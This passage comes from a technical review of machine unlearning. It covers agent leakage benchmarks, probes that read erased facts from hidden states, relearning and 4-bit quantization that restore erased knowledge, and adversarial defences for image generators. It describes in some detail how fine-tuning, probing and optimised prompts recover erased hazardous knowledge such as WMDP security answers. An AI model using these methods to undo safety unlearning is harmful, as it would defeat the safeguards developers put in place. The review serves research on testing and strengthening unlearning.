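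Translating the questions recovered far less. Gupta and colleagues asked the models the questions in seven other languages, without adversarial wording, and counted 33 leaks in 1,116 responses (2.95%). Here they counted a response as a leak when its ROUGE-L score exceeded 0.3, instead of using the judge, and they warn against comparing the two rates directly. The measure may also miss leaks, because a correct answer in Japanese would share almost no words with the reference if the program compared responses with the English originals. The rates for Japanese, Arabic and Hindi were zero. In German, all four methods leaked at 10%, which could reflect names and other words that German and English share.

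### When the model is part of an agent

A company may use an unlearned model to run an agent, a program that reasons in several steps, looks things up and calls other software. A secret can then appear outside the final answer. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checks six places: the agent's reasoning, its requests to tools, the tools' results, retrieved passages, the final answer and a summary the agent writes afterwards. A query counts as a leak if the secret appears in any of them.

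The dataset describes 5,000 invented people, each with a date of birth, an address, an occupation and an employer. The agent should forget 1,000 of them. Yu and colleagues put each secret in only one place, either the weights, the prompt, or a store of documents or records that the agent can search.

This design includes the control that Gupta and colleagues lack. When the secrets are in the prompt or the store, the model has never trained on them. In that case, direct questions modelled on TOFU recovered 2.5% of the information from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 77.9% when the secrets were in its weights. On multiple-choice questions with four options, accuracy was 24% without the secrets in the weights and 100% with them. Guessing therefore contributes very little here, mainly because a date of birth is much harder to guess than a novelist's gender.

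Yu and colleagues also report that, with Llama-3.1-8B, the agent leaked secrets on 22% of queries when they were in the prompt, 60% when they were in text passages and 86% when they were in a database, even though the usual benchmarks found nothing. These leaks do not mean that unlearning failed, because the input supplied the secrets and no change to the weights could have helped. The finding matters to a company that has to delete a customer's data, because a model can get a clean result on TOFU while an agent using it still leaks that data from the company's database.

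Filtering only part of an agent's output can give a similarly false impression. Yu and colleagues tested StaR, a method that removes sensitive steps from the agent's reasoning. When the agent was asked for one person's date of birth, its final answer no longer included the date, but its log still showed the date in the database's reply. StaR did not change the overall leakage rate when the secrets were in the database.

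The results for secrets in the weights are more relevant to unlearning. Before unlearning, the Llama agent leaked just under 70% of these secrets, most often in its summary. The researchers then applied twenty published methods, and none demonstrably removed the secrets. Most models still revealed them when asked directly, stopped working as agents or failed to match a retrained reference. Training the model to refuse did make it resist the questions, but nothing showed that the information was gone. Only one approach suppressed the secrets selectively, and it leaves the weights unchanged. It detects questions about the people to be forgotten and scrambles their names before the model processes them.

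To keep broken agents from winning, the benchmark multiplies three factors:

$$K = (1 - \text{leakage})\,(1 - |\text{change on people to keep}|)\,(1 - \text{added failures})$$

An agent that leaks 10% of the secrets, changes its leakage for people whose information should be kept by 5 percentage points, and breaks down in an extra 20% of runs scores 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.68. An agent that breaks down every time scores zero if the original never did. The last factor proved necessary because when the researchers loaded an adapter that had not been trained on the secrets, leakage fell to zero but the agent broke down on 92.8% of queries.

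Scrambling the names scored 0.91 on Mistral-7B and 0.92 on Qwen3.5-9B, so a high score is attainable. The top method differed between base models, so a ranking on one model is a poor guide to another. The questions were fixed in advance and not adapted to earlier replies, so a determined user could probably extract more knowledge.

### What the hidden states still contain

A model can keep a fact in its activations without showing it in its output. A language model multiplies its final activation, or hidden state, by a matrix $W$ to get a score for each token. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a fact that only shifts every score by the same amount has no effect on the output.

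Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, with scores $r_1 + 2r_2$ and $-r_1 + 2r_2$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two numbers in the hidden state. Let $r_2$ be 1 if an author writes historical fiction and −1 if she writes romance. With $r_1 = 0.5$, the scores are 2.5 and 1.5 for historical fiction and −1.5 and −2.5 for romance. The probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27 for both genres, so someone who sees only the output can't tell the genre, even though it can be read directly from $r_2$.

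Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, turn this observation into a theorem. Let $S$ be the sensitive fact, $R$ the hidden state, $Z$ the next token and $C$ the text so far. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Under the theorem's assumptions,

$$I(S;R) \ge \frac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}(\mu_S)$$

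Here $\mu_S$ is the part of the hidden state that varies with the fact along one direction, $N$ measures its spread, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise in that direction, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the final matrix responds to that direction. If $\mu_S$ is normally distributed with variance 3 and the noise has variance 1, the hidden state contains at least one bit about the fact. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the output reveals at most 0.03 nats, or about 0.04 bits. Changing the final matrix can therefore keep a fact almost entirely out of the output while leaving it in the hidden state.

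The theorem adds less to the two-token example than it seems to. Its second bound holds the text $C$ fixed, but the model computes its hidden state from that same text. Once $C$ is fixed, the next token gives no further information about the fact in any model, even one that always answers correctly. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish unlearned models from ordinary ones, so the evidence has to come from the experiments.

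Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a decoder, or probe, on the hidden states at each layer, which requires full access to the model. They trained each probe on 80% of the questions and answers in the forget set, then had it write answers to the other 20%. One question, from a news article, was about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. Models unlearned with NPO, with SimNPO and with a version of NPO hardened against further training answered 2004, 2000 and 2001, respectively. Probes a few layers before the output answered 2005 for all three models.

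Probes also recovered more knowledge than the models' own output revealed on much of TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. RMU did particularly badly on WMDP. Li and colleagues had found that simple classifiers could barely pick the right option from an RMU-unlearned model's activations, but a probe that writes free text recovered much more. A multiple-choice classifier tests only whether a few options can be ranked, so its failure is weak evidence that the knowledge has gone.

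Because the probe is tested on held-out questions, it can't simply repeat memorised answers, but it can still use knowledge from outside the model being tested. The split is by question, so on TOFU the probe may train on some facts about an author and then answer related questions about the same person. The paper reports no probes on a model that never learned the material, so it is unclear how much of the recovered information comes from the probe's training. The year 2005 is hard to explain that way unless another training question mentions it, but it is a single example.

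### Training the hidden states to defeat a probe

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a remedy, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS). Like REPO, which uses a discriminator against toxic text, it sets two networks against each other. Probes at four layers learn to recover the forgotten text, and the model trains to make them fail:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{NPO}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}} - \frac{\beta}{4}\sum_{\ell} L_{\text{probe}}^{(\ell)}$$

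The minus sign rewards the model when even a well-trained probe has a high loss. The table shows results for 20 erased TOFU authors with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The first and last columns give the percentage of answers that imply the correct answer. The middle column measures how often a sample of 64 answers to a question includes a correct one.

| Method | Erased authors | Erased authors, 64 samples | Other authors |
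|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 26.7 | 84.3 | 30.9 |
| NPO | 18.6 | 75.9 | 29.6 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 | 76.4 | 32.2 |
| RMU | 17.4 | 96.7 | 35.4 |
| PARS | 13.0 | 73.7 | 34.7 |

PARS forgets the most without losing knowledge of the other authors, but its lead is modest. The paper's introduction claims "perfect" forgetting on TOFU and an 82.7% reduction in the 64-sample measure, but neither claim matches these figures. An optimised prompt also recovered less of the erased text from PARS than from the other methods, though only slightly less than from NPO. On news articles, PARS still answered 40.1% of ordinary questions about the erased material, down from 63.7% before unlearning.

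The middle column needs a control for lucky guesses. A model with a 2% chance of guessing right on each attempt would produce at least one correct answer in 64 samples 73% of the time, almost exactly PARS's rate. RMU's 96.7% is higher than the rate for the model before unlearning, so leftover knowledge alone can't explain it. RMU may have made the answers more varied, which would make a lucky correct answer more likely.

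PARS took about two hours longer to train than NPO and needed 15% to 50% more memory. As with REPO, a stronger probe might find what these probes missed.

### How an edit can reveal its target

Unlearning can leave evidence of what was erased. Reisizadeh and colleagues also used a membership test that compares the probability of the least expected tokens in a text with that of the alternatives. The forgotten text scored −1.8 before unlearning, between −3.1 and −6.3 with the earlier methods, and −104.6 with PARS. The paper counts a lower score as better. But a model that had never seen the text would not be expected to assign it such a low probability, so a score this extreme could let an outsider identify the text the developer tried to erase. Dorna and colleagues' benchmark penalises the gradient difference method for the same reason.

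Comparing weights can also reveal what was erased from an image model when the original weights are public, as Stable Diffusion's are. In the two-number example of UCE above, the edit changes the output for the erased concept from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and leaves the protected concept's output alone, so comparing the matrix before and after the edit identifies the erased concept. In a real model, neighbouring concepts shift as well, so the comparison may point to a group of similar artists instead of one. This hardly matters when the erased concept is nudity, but if a private person asked a company to remove her face, the edit could reveal her request.

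## Testing for erased knowledge by further training or compression

Suppose a developer makes a language model forget when the World Health Organization was founded, and someone then trains the model on a page that gives the year as 1948. A correct answer afterwards does not show whether the unlearning worked, because the page supplied the year. Some researchers count the training steps a model needs to relearn erased material, and treat fast relearning as a sign that the knowledge was still there. But they rarely know how many steps a model without the knowledge would have needed.

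Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by retraining the model on some of the erased facts and testing it only on others.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger begin with a definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, let $\theta$ be the weights after the original training, and let $U$ be the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the answer if and only if

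$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information. If the true year had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should be no different, except by chance. If the two years were equally likely beforehand and someone could work out the right one from the weights 90% of the time, the weights would still contain at least 0.53 bits of the one-bit answer. The definition only suits facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

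No one can compute this quantity for a real model, so the researchers estimate it with a test:

1. Collect facts that are independent of one another. Knowing that *Pac-Man* came out in 1980, for example, does not help anyone work out that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

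Retraining the model on material about *Pac-Man* can't teach it about the king. If it can again give the year he took the throne afterwards, that year must have been in its weights all along.

Most experiments used Llama 3 8B. Each dataset had five splits of 157 multiple-choice questions, and the model retrained on four splits (628 questions) and answered the fifth. Three datasets covered knowledge from pretraining, the model's original training on a large body of text: the years of twentieth-century events, school and university subjects from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without near-duplicate questions. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. All three methods used plain sentences instead of the test questions, so that the model would forget the facts and not just one format.

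The recovery rate compares the unlearned model with the original after both have had the same retraining:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on the held-out facts}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on the held-out facts}}$$

If the original model scores 70% after retraining and the unlearned model rises from 30% to 63%, the recovery rate is 63 ÷ 70, or 90%. When Deeb and Roger limited the loss of accuracy on other material to 5%, they found recovery rates of at least 88% with every method for facts from pretraining. Even when they made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining brought back much of the model's knowledge of historical dates.

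The recovery rate formula makes no allowance for guessing, so a rate of 88% does not mean that 88% of the knowledge survived. In the example, a model that knew nothing would score about 25% on four-option questions and so have a recovery rate of 36%. Correcting for guessing by subtracting 25 points from both scores gives (63 − 25) ÷ (70 − 25), or 84%, instead of 90%, which is too small a difference to change the conclusion.

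### Why newly taught facts are easier to erase

The fourth dataset, which pairs random names with random birth years, served partly as a check on the method. A model that had never seen these birth years scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones after retraining, so the retraining taught it very little about them.

The results were quite different for the other models, which learned the invented birthdays through fine-tuning before unlearning them. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers were below 35%, not far from guessing. An early version of the paper reported that these birthdays came back too, but its dataset listed some names twice with different birth years. A reviewer's question about duplicates revealed the error.

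In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post about the paper, Roger uses the corrected result to warn that benchmarks such as TOFU may make unlearning look more reliable than it is for knowledge from pretraining, because they also teach a model invented facts shortly before unlearning. He suspects that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that later training easily reverses. A commenter suggested instead that the model memorises each random birthday in isolation because the birthdays have nothing in common. Roger replied that the exact years of historical events seem nearly as isolated, yet the model recovered those. The experiments can't settle the matter because they include only one dataset of newly taught facts.

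A low recovery rate is also harder to interpret than a high one. Deeb and Roger taught the birthdays to the first half of a model's layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half, so the model certainly still had them. Accuracy on the erased birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. The test can therefore find hidden birthdays, which makes it more plausible that gradient difference removed them in the main experiment. But if a method hid every fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others. The test also needs independent facts, so it can't measure whether a model has lost a general skill such as programming.

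Another commenter objected that the test might be too strict. Even a perfect edit that removed everything about Harry Potter could leave a gap with a recognisable shape, which a little training might fill. Roger answered that a gap so easy to fill would offer little reassurance, since a determined person might reconstruct the missing facts from its shape. He is right under the information definition, because facts that can be inferred from the gap are still recoverable from the weights.

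*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) hypothesizes that retraining on some erased facts restores others because unlearning adds a single inhibitor that blocks all of them in certain contexts. Removing the block for a few facts would then remove it for the rest. Consistent with this, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, recovered most of an RMU model's lost WMDP accuracy with very little training on unrelated material.

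### Concepts that come back by accident

People usually fine-tune an image generator to teach it something new, not to recover concepts its developer erased. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested whether this ordinary fine-tuning brings erased concepts back. In one experiment, they erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities. In another, they erased cars, ships and birds and fine-tuned on other objects. The table shows how often the erased concepts were recognisable, in per cent.

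| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
| SalUn | 36.3 | 93.9 | 83.1 | 91.3 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

The celebrity figures are good evidence that the knowledge stayed in the weights, because photographs of other people can't teach a model what Jennifer Aniston looks like. Some models also produced an erased object when prompted for something else. For example, one that was supposed to have forgotten cars generated a car when prompted for an airplane.

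George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, found the same effect when they fine-tuned edited models on a series of ten other subjects. After ESD erased golf balls from a model, a classifier found them in none of its pictures, but fine-tuning raised the rate to 54%. The rate rose from 0% to 46% with SalUn and from 1% to 11% with UCE. The researchers had screened the fine-tuning pictures for golf balls. The Van Gogh result is less clear because the fine-tuning pictures included Impressionist and Neo-Impressionist styles, which could have taught the model some of his style again.

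*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) summarises *The Illusion of Unlearning* as showing revival with every method. The tables in *The Illusion of Unlearning* are more mixed, and UCE, MACE and Receler often stayed below the threshold for revival. However, that threshold is strict, requiring both a classifier accuracy of 30% and a CLIP score within 0.02 of the original model's. After MACE had erased nudity, fine-tuning raised the classifier's rate from 16% to 70%, but this does not count as revival in the tables because the CLIP score stayed low.

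UCE's resistance to fine-tuning is surprising, because adding noise alone could bring back the concepts it had erased. Resistance to further training therefore does not prove that a concept has been removed either.

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the revivals with a simplified linear model. In this model, fine-tuning restores a concept to the extent that its updates overlap with the concept's forgotten directions, and they prove that any overlap, however small, restores some of the concept. For example, if the forgotten direction is (1, 0), an update of (0.1, 2) points almost entirely in another direction but still moves the model 0.1 along the forgotten one.

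### Shared wording and shared subject

Researchers usually explained a language model's accidental recovery of erased knowledge by a shared subject between the new training text and the erased text. For instance, training on a description of Harry Potter can bring back erased passages from the novels. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main experiments supporting this explanation had used more training steps for text on closely related subjects than for unrelated text. With equal numbers of steps, the advantage of related text largely disappeared, and in the Harry Potter test meaningless filler text restored about as much as text about the character.

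Their own experiments used TOFU models that had unlearned ten invented authors, and tested whether further training let the models give the authors' full names again. Training on other facts about the same authors restored few names, but training on questions with the same sentence form about different authors restored many more. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, the related facts restored no names, while the similar questions restored some within a few updates. A name such as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti is hard to guess, and the test accepted only exact matches, so the models must have retained the names. Facts taught by fine-tuning can evidently return too, despite the birthday result.

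Yoon and colleagues conclude that unlearning partly suppresses a form of answer, and that training the model on that form lifts the suppression. They propose rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning, which reduced this recovery and made forgetting faster.

### How rounding can undo an edit

Compressing a model can test for erased knowledge without further training, so the test itself can't teach the model anything. Companies often compress models by quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that quantization alone can bring erased text back.

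With $N$ bits per weight, a common scheme rounds each weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

$$Q(w) = \Delta\cdot\text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

In the paper's example, the largest weight is 200, so the step is 200 ÷ 8 = 25 at 4 bits and 200 ÷ 128 = 1.56 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33. At 8 bits, the two values round to about 29.7 and 32.8, so the edit survives. At 4 bits, both round to 25, and the edit is lost. If edits to most weights are lost this way, the compressed unlearned model is nearly the same as the compressed original.

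A small edit to a weight survives 4-bit rounding if it crosses the boundary between two rounded values. If those values are 25 apart, a move from 37 to 38 crosses the boundary at 37.5 and changes the rounded weight from 25 to 50. Zhang and colleagues are therefore not quite right that only changes larger than 12.5 alter a 4-bit model. For a weight at a random position between two boundaries, an edit of 3 has a 3 ÷ 25, or 12%, chance of crossing one. *QUAIL* (2026) also frames the argument in terms of chance, saying that an edit smaller than half a step has a significant chance of disappearing.

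Developers keep unlearning edits small to preserve the model's other abilities. They do this by using a low learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The highest rate in the MUSE benchmark is 0.00001, a thirtieth of the peak rate in Llama 3 8B's original training.

Zhang and colleagues tested six methods on MUSE's news articles and Harry Potter books. The table shows how closely the models' continuations of passages from the books matched the original text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

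| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained reference | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, other predictions held steady | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

Rounding did not make the reference model, which serves as the control, any better at reproducing books it was never trained on, so the text the other models recovered after rounding was already in their weights. Plain gradient ascent passes only because it destroyed the model, which also scored zero on the material it was meant to keep. With the methods that protect other abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Rounding more carefully, by either of two methods, gave similar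 results on the news articles.

The obvious remedy is to make larger edits. Zhang and colleagues' version, SURE, raises the learning rate but updates only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the forget set. Combined with NPO, it kept recitation at 0.0 even at 4 bits. Combined with gradient difference, however, it lowered the score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2, and the researchers describe the method as unstable and very sensitive to its settings. Later methods do better. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) kept recitation of the news articles at 5.8 and of the books at 0.9 after 4-bit rounding. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits, though its models lost some general ability at 4 bits.

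### Why behaviour changes before knowledge

Rounding explains how an edit can disappear without training, but not why brief training undoes edits so effectively. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, using small models trained on an artificial language with known grammar rules. They fine-tuned the models on text that used only some of the rules, such as three out of six, without a loss penalising the others.

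The models soon stopped writing sentences that used the dropped rules, but they still interpreted such sentences correctly in their input and used them to predict what came next. This ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training. A model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one showed a similar delay.

Different processes seem to suppress the behaviour and erase the underlying representation. Halving the learning rate doubled the time it took to suppress the behaviour but quadrupled the time it took to lose the representation. That fourfold increase would be expected if the knowledge wears away through the accumulated noise of many small updates. If so, most unlearning runs, which are short, would end long before the knowledge is gone, and later training would only have to reverse the change in behaviour.

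### Edits in the easiest directions to restore

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, look for the cause in the directions along which unlearning changes a model's activations. They collect activations on the forget set and find their principal components, the directions along which the activations vary. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest.

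Gradient ascent and the other losses they examined mostly changed the dominant components. To see what happened next, the researchers measured how much of each change a later round of training reversed. With $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ for the activations before unlearning, after it and after retraining, the recovery ratio along component $v_k$ is

$$\frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\; v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\; v_k\rangle}$$

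Suppose an activation has a value of 5 along a dominant component and 1 along a minor one. Unlearning changes these values to 1 and 0, and retraining then changes them to 4.8 and 0.1. Retraining has reversed 95% of the change along the dominant component (3.8 ÷ 4) and 10% of the change along the minor one (0.1 ÷ 1). In the experiments, retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change along dominant components and much less along minor ones.

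A simplified theory predicts this difference. If a component has variance $\sigma_k^2$, then after $T$ steps of retraining

$$\text{recovery ratio} \approx 1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

where $c$ is a constant. At a point where $cT$ is 0.03, a component with a variance of 100 has recovered 95% of its change and one with a variance of 1 only 3%. Many examples share the dominant directions, so nearly any training on similar text pushes the activations back along them.

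The remedy, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the average activation's direction and the dominant components from each activation before computing the forgetting loss. For example, an activation of (5, 1) enters the loss as (0, 1), so the loss does little to change the first number. Xiao and colleagues tested MCU on Llama 3.1 8B with Deeb and Roger's procedure. They combined MCU with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which turns the outputs of the feed-forward layers away from their old directions. CIR, an earlier technique, removes dominant directions from the weight updates. The table shows percentage accuracy on WMDP's computer security questions and on MMLU.

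| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

The last combination comes close to the 25% expected from guessing, but CIR accounts for most of the improvement, and MCU on its own hardly helps RMU. Xiao and colleagues stress the gap between accuracy before and after retraining, which MCU narrows from 17.0 points to 5.7 in the last two rows. Half of that gain comes from a higher score before retraining, since MLP Breaking with CIR had scored below guessing. Accuracy after retraining, which MCU lowers from 37.2% to 31.6%, is the better measure of what MCU adds.

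The researchers also subtracted the same number of other directions, and this comparison supports the theory better. Accuracy after retraining was 36.9% with mid-ranking components and 37.6% with random directions, about the same as without MCU. Avoiding the dominant components therefore matters, as the theory predicts.

### Which weights move, and how far

Earlier work by Siddiqui and co-authors suggested that the farther unlearning moves the weights from their original values, the harder the knowledge is to restore. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, point out that random damage also moves the weights a long way. They argue that an edit lasts if it changes weights that only the forgotten material uses.

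In a linear layer, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the input activation that the weight multiplies. If an input channel is inactive on ordinary text, training on that text doesn't change the channel's weights, so an edit to them remains.

Their score, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), measures how well an edit fits this description. For a weight $W_{ij}$ whose input channel has activation strength $x_j^f$ on the forget set and $x_j^r$ on the retain set, the importance to each is

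$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f}$$

With $D$ for the squared changes to the weights, the score is

$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

Suppose there are two weights of size 1. The first has activations of 4 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set, and the second has the reverse, so $F$ is (4, 0.25) and $R$ is (0.25, 4). An edit that changes only the first weight by 1 scores 1.00 − 0.06 = 0.94. An edit that changes both by 1 moves the model farther, but it scores zero. (The paper's own values run as high as 9.2, which this formula can't produce, so they are presumably on a different scale.)

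Chen and colleagues tested how well FRAG and distance predict how much erased TOFU text returns after retraining on a mixture of forget and retain data. Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation with recovery was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance, where −1 would mean that a higher score always went with less recovery. Without the models from their own method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10, so FRAG's advantage does not depend on a method built to score well.

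FRAG mainly distinguishes selective edits from diffuse ones, and is much worse at separating methods that change nearly all the weights a little. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, RMU recovered over three times as much as NPO on average, even though their scores (0.004 for RMU and 0.000 for NPO) would make RMU slightly more robust.

The resulting method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), sets to zero the weights that matter most to the forget set and least to the retain set, much as ConceptPrune does in image models. On the same model, retraining on the mixture raised a measure of how easily the erased text can be extracted from 0.055 to 0.104 with FRP, compared with 0.126 to 0.331 with NPO, 0.105 to 0.742 with RMU, and 0.064 to 0.071 for the retrained reference model. However, FRP's utility score was only 0.38, compared with 0.60 for the reference. With a milder setting, utility was 0.49,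 about the same as NPO's, and the extraction measure rose only to 0.201.

Hazardous knowledge was harder to remove. On WMDP's computer security questions, FRP lowered the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 58.3% to 42.9%, and retraining on harmless data did not raise it again. After RMU, retraining raised accuracy from 47.9% to 55.2%. But FRP also reduced the model's MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%, and 42.9% on the security questions is still far above guessing, so the model retained much of the knowledge even without retraining.

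## Methods that make erased knowledge harder to restore

A developer who expects attacks on an unlearned model can run them first and train the model to withstand them. This technique, called adversarial training, was first developed for image classifiers. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines it with ESD in a method called AdvUnlearn.

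### Training against recovery attempts

AdvUnlearn alternates between two tasks. It searches for a small change to the prompt that brings the erased concept back, then trains the model against the changed prompt, and repeats both with the updated model. With $c_{\text{adv}}$ for the changed prompt and $c_r$ for prompts the model should still follow, training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{ESD}}(c_{\text{adv}}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_r) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c_r)\rVert^2\right]$$

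The second term uses 243 ordinary prompts, and a language model checks that none relates to the erased concept. The table shows how the method developed when the erased concept was nudity. Attack success is the percentage of cases in which an optimised prompt restored the concept.

| Version | Part trained | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.2 | 18.2 |
| ESD with adversarial training | Denoiser | 43.5 | 26.5 |
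| The same with the second term | Denoiser | 64.8 | 19.9 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.5 | 59.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.1 | 19.3 |

In the denoiser, the second term restored image quality but removed most of the added resistance. Training the text encoder instead gave a much better balance between quality and resistance. AdvUnlearn also lowered attack success from 36% with ESD to 2% for Van Gogh's style, and from 60% to 6% for churches. Training takes 1,000 rounds of 79 seconds each, or about 22 hours on one graphics card.

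The FID understates the damage AdvUnlearn does to the model, which lost over a third of its composition score in tests by Komaei Koma and colleagues. AdvUnlearn is also weaker against attacks that optimise an embedding instead of words, which succeeded in 24% to 48% of cases across six concepts. And because the protection sits in the text encoder, anyone with a downloaded copy can remove it by putting the original encoder back, as with Safe-CLIP.

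*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) works in two stages. The first uses adversarial training only to find a thorough set of inputs that revive the concept. The second erases the concept in a single round of fine-tuning, using an anchor concept to limit the damage. *SuMa* (2025) reports that STEREO withstands an embedding attack that defeats AdvUnlearn, but reduces image quality. Lu and colleagues similarly found that STEREO resisted optimised embeddings but damaged unrelated concepts.

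Later methods try to reduce this drawback. *SuMa* maps the whole region of embeddings that produces a concept onto the region for a closely related concept, such as garbage trucks onto semi-trailer trucks. *AEGIS*, by Fengpeng Li and co-authors (2026), needs no retain data. When an update that preserves other abilities would work against the erasure, the method removes the conflicting part.

### Making relearning damage the model

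A model that resists prompts for an erased concept can still be trained on that concept again. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) starts from the observation that related concepts left in the model make relearning easier. For example, a model that has unlearned nudity can still depict skin, so it has less to relearn.

One method adds a second objective to an existing unlearning technique. The model should behave like any other unlearned model in ordinary use, but if someone fine-tunes it on the erased concept, its knowledge of related harmless concepts should break down. For example, someone who tried to restore nudity would also damage the model's ability to draw skin. The method was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL.

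Such a trap protects the model only if the damage is harder to repair than the original erasure was to undo. Someone who can train the model on nudity can presumably also train it on skin to repair the damage. The trap might also affect users who aren't trying to restore the erased concept. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning on unrelated pictures can bring erased concepts back, and similar training might set off the damage.

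### Erasing the concept from the denoiser's own layers

Most of the robust methods for image generators change how the model responds to text. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *No Concept Escapes the Audit* that this leaves the denoiser still able to draw the concept. Many methods edit the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers, which hold only 2.23% of the denoiser's weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

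They use an audit that Aakash Sen Sharma and co-authors proposed in 2024. The auditor gives the denoiser a half-finished latent representation that already contains information about the concept, and checks whether the model completes it. The method that Deng and colleagues built around this audit, AVCE, has three stages:

1. Search for embeddings that reproduce the concept but lie far from its name, and combine the directions found into one anchor embedding.
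2. Edit the cross-attention matrices at that anchor with a formula similar to UCE's. Then edit the self-attention layers, through which different parts of the picture influence one another without any direct input from the text.
3. Fine-tune both kinds of layer in turn. While training self-attention, restore the original cross-attention weights, so that those weights cannot hide what self-attention still does.

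The edit to self-attention shrinks the directions along which the concept appears. With $\Sigma$ for the average spread of the concept's activations and $\kappa$ for the strength, the new matrix is

$$W_{\text{new}} = W\,(I + \kappa\Sigma)^{-1}$$

If a golf ball produces the activation (2, 0) and $\kappa$ is 1, the edit divides the first number of every activation by 1 + 2² = 5 and leaves the second unchanged. The layer then treats (2, 1) as (0.4, 1).

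The table shows results after each method erased ten objects from SDXL. The first two columns are percentages, and the second gives the range across three attacks that search for prompts. In the last column, a lower score means the audit found less of the concept.

| Method | Objects still recognised | Attack success | Audit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.2 | 97.6–99.2 | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 69.3 | 69.7–81.3 | 0.69 |
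| STEREO | 72.2 | 68.2–80.4 | 0.62 |
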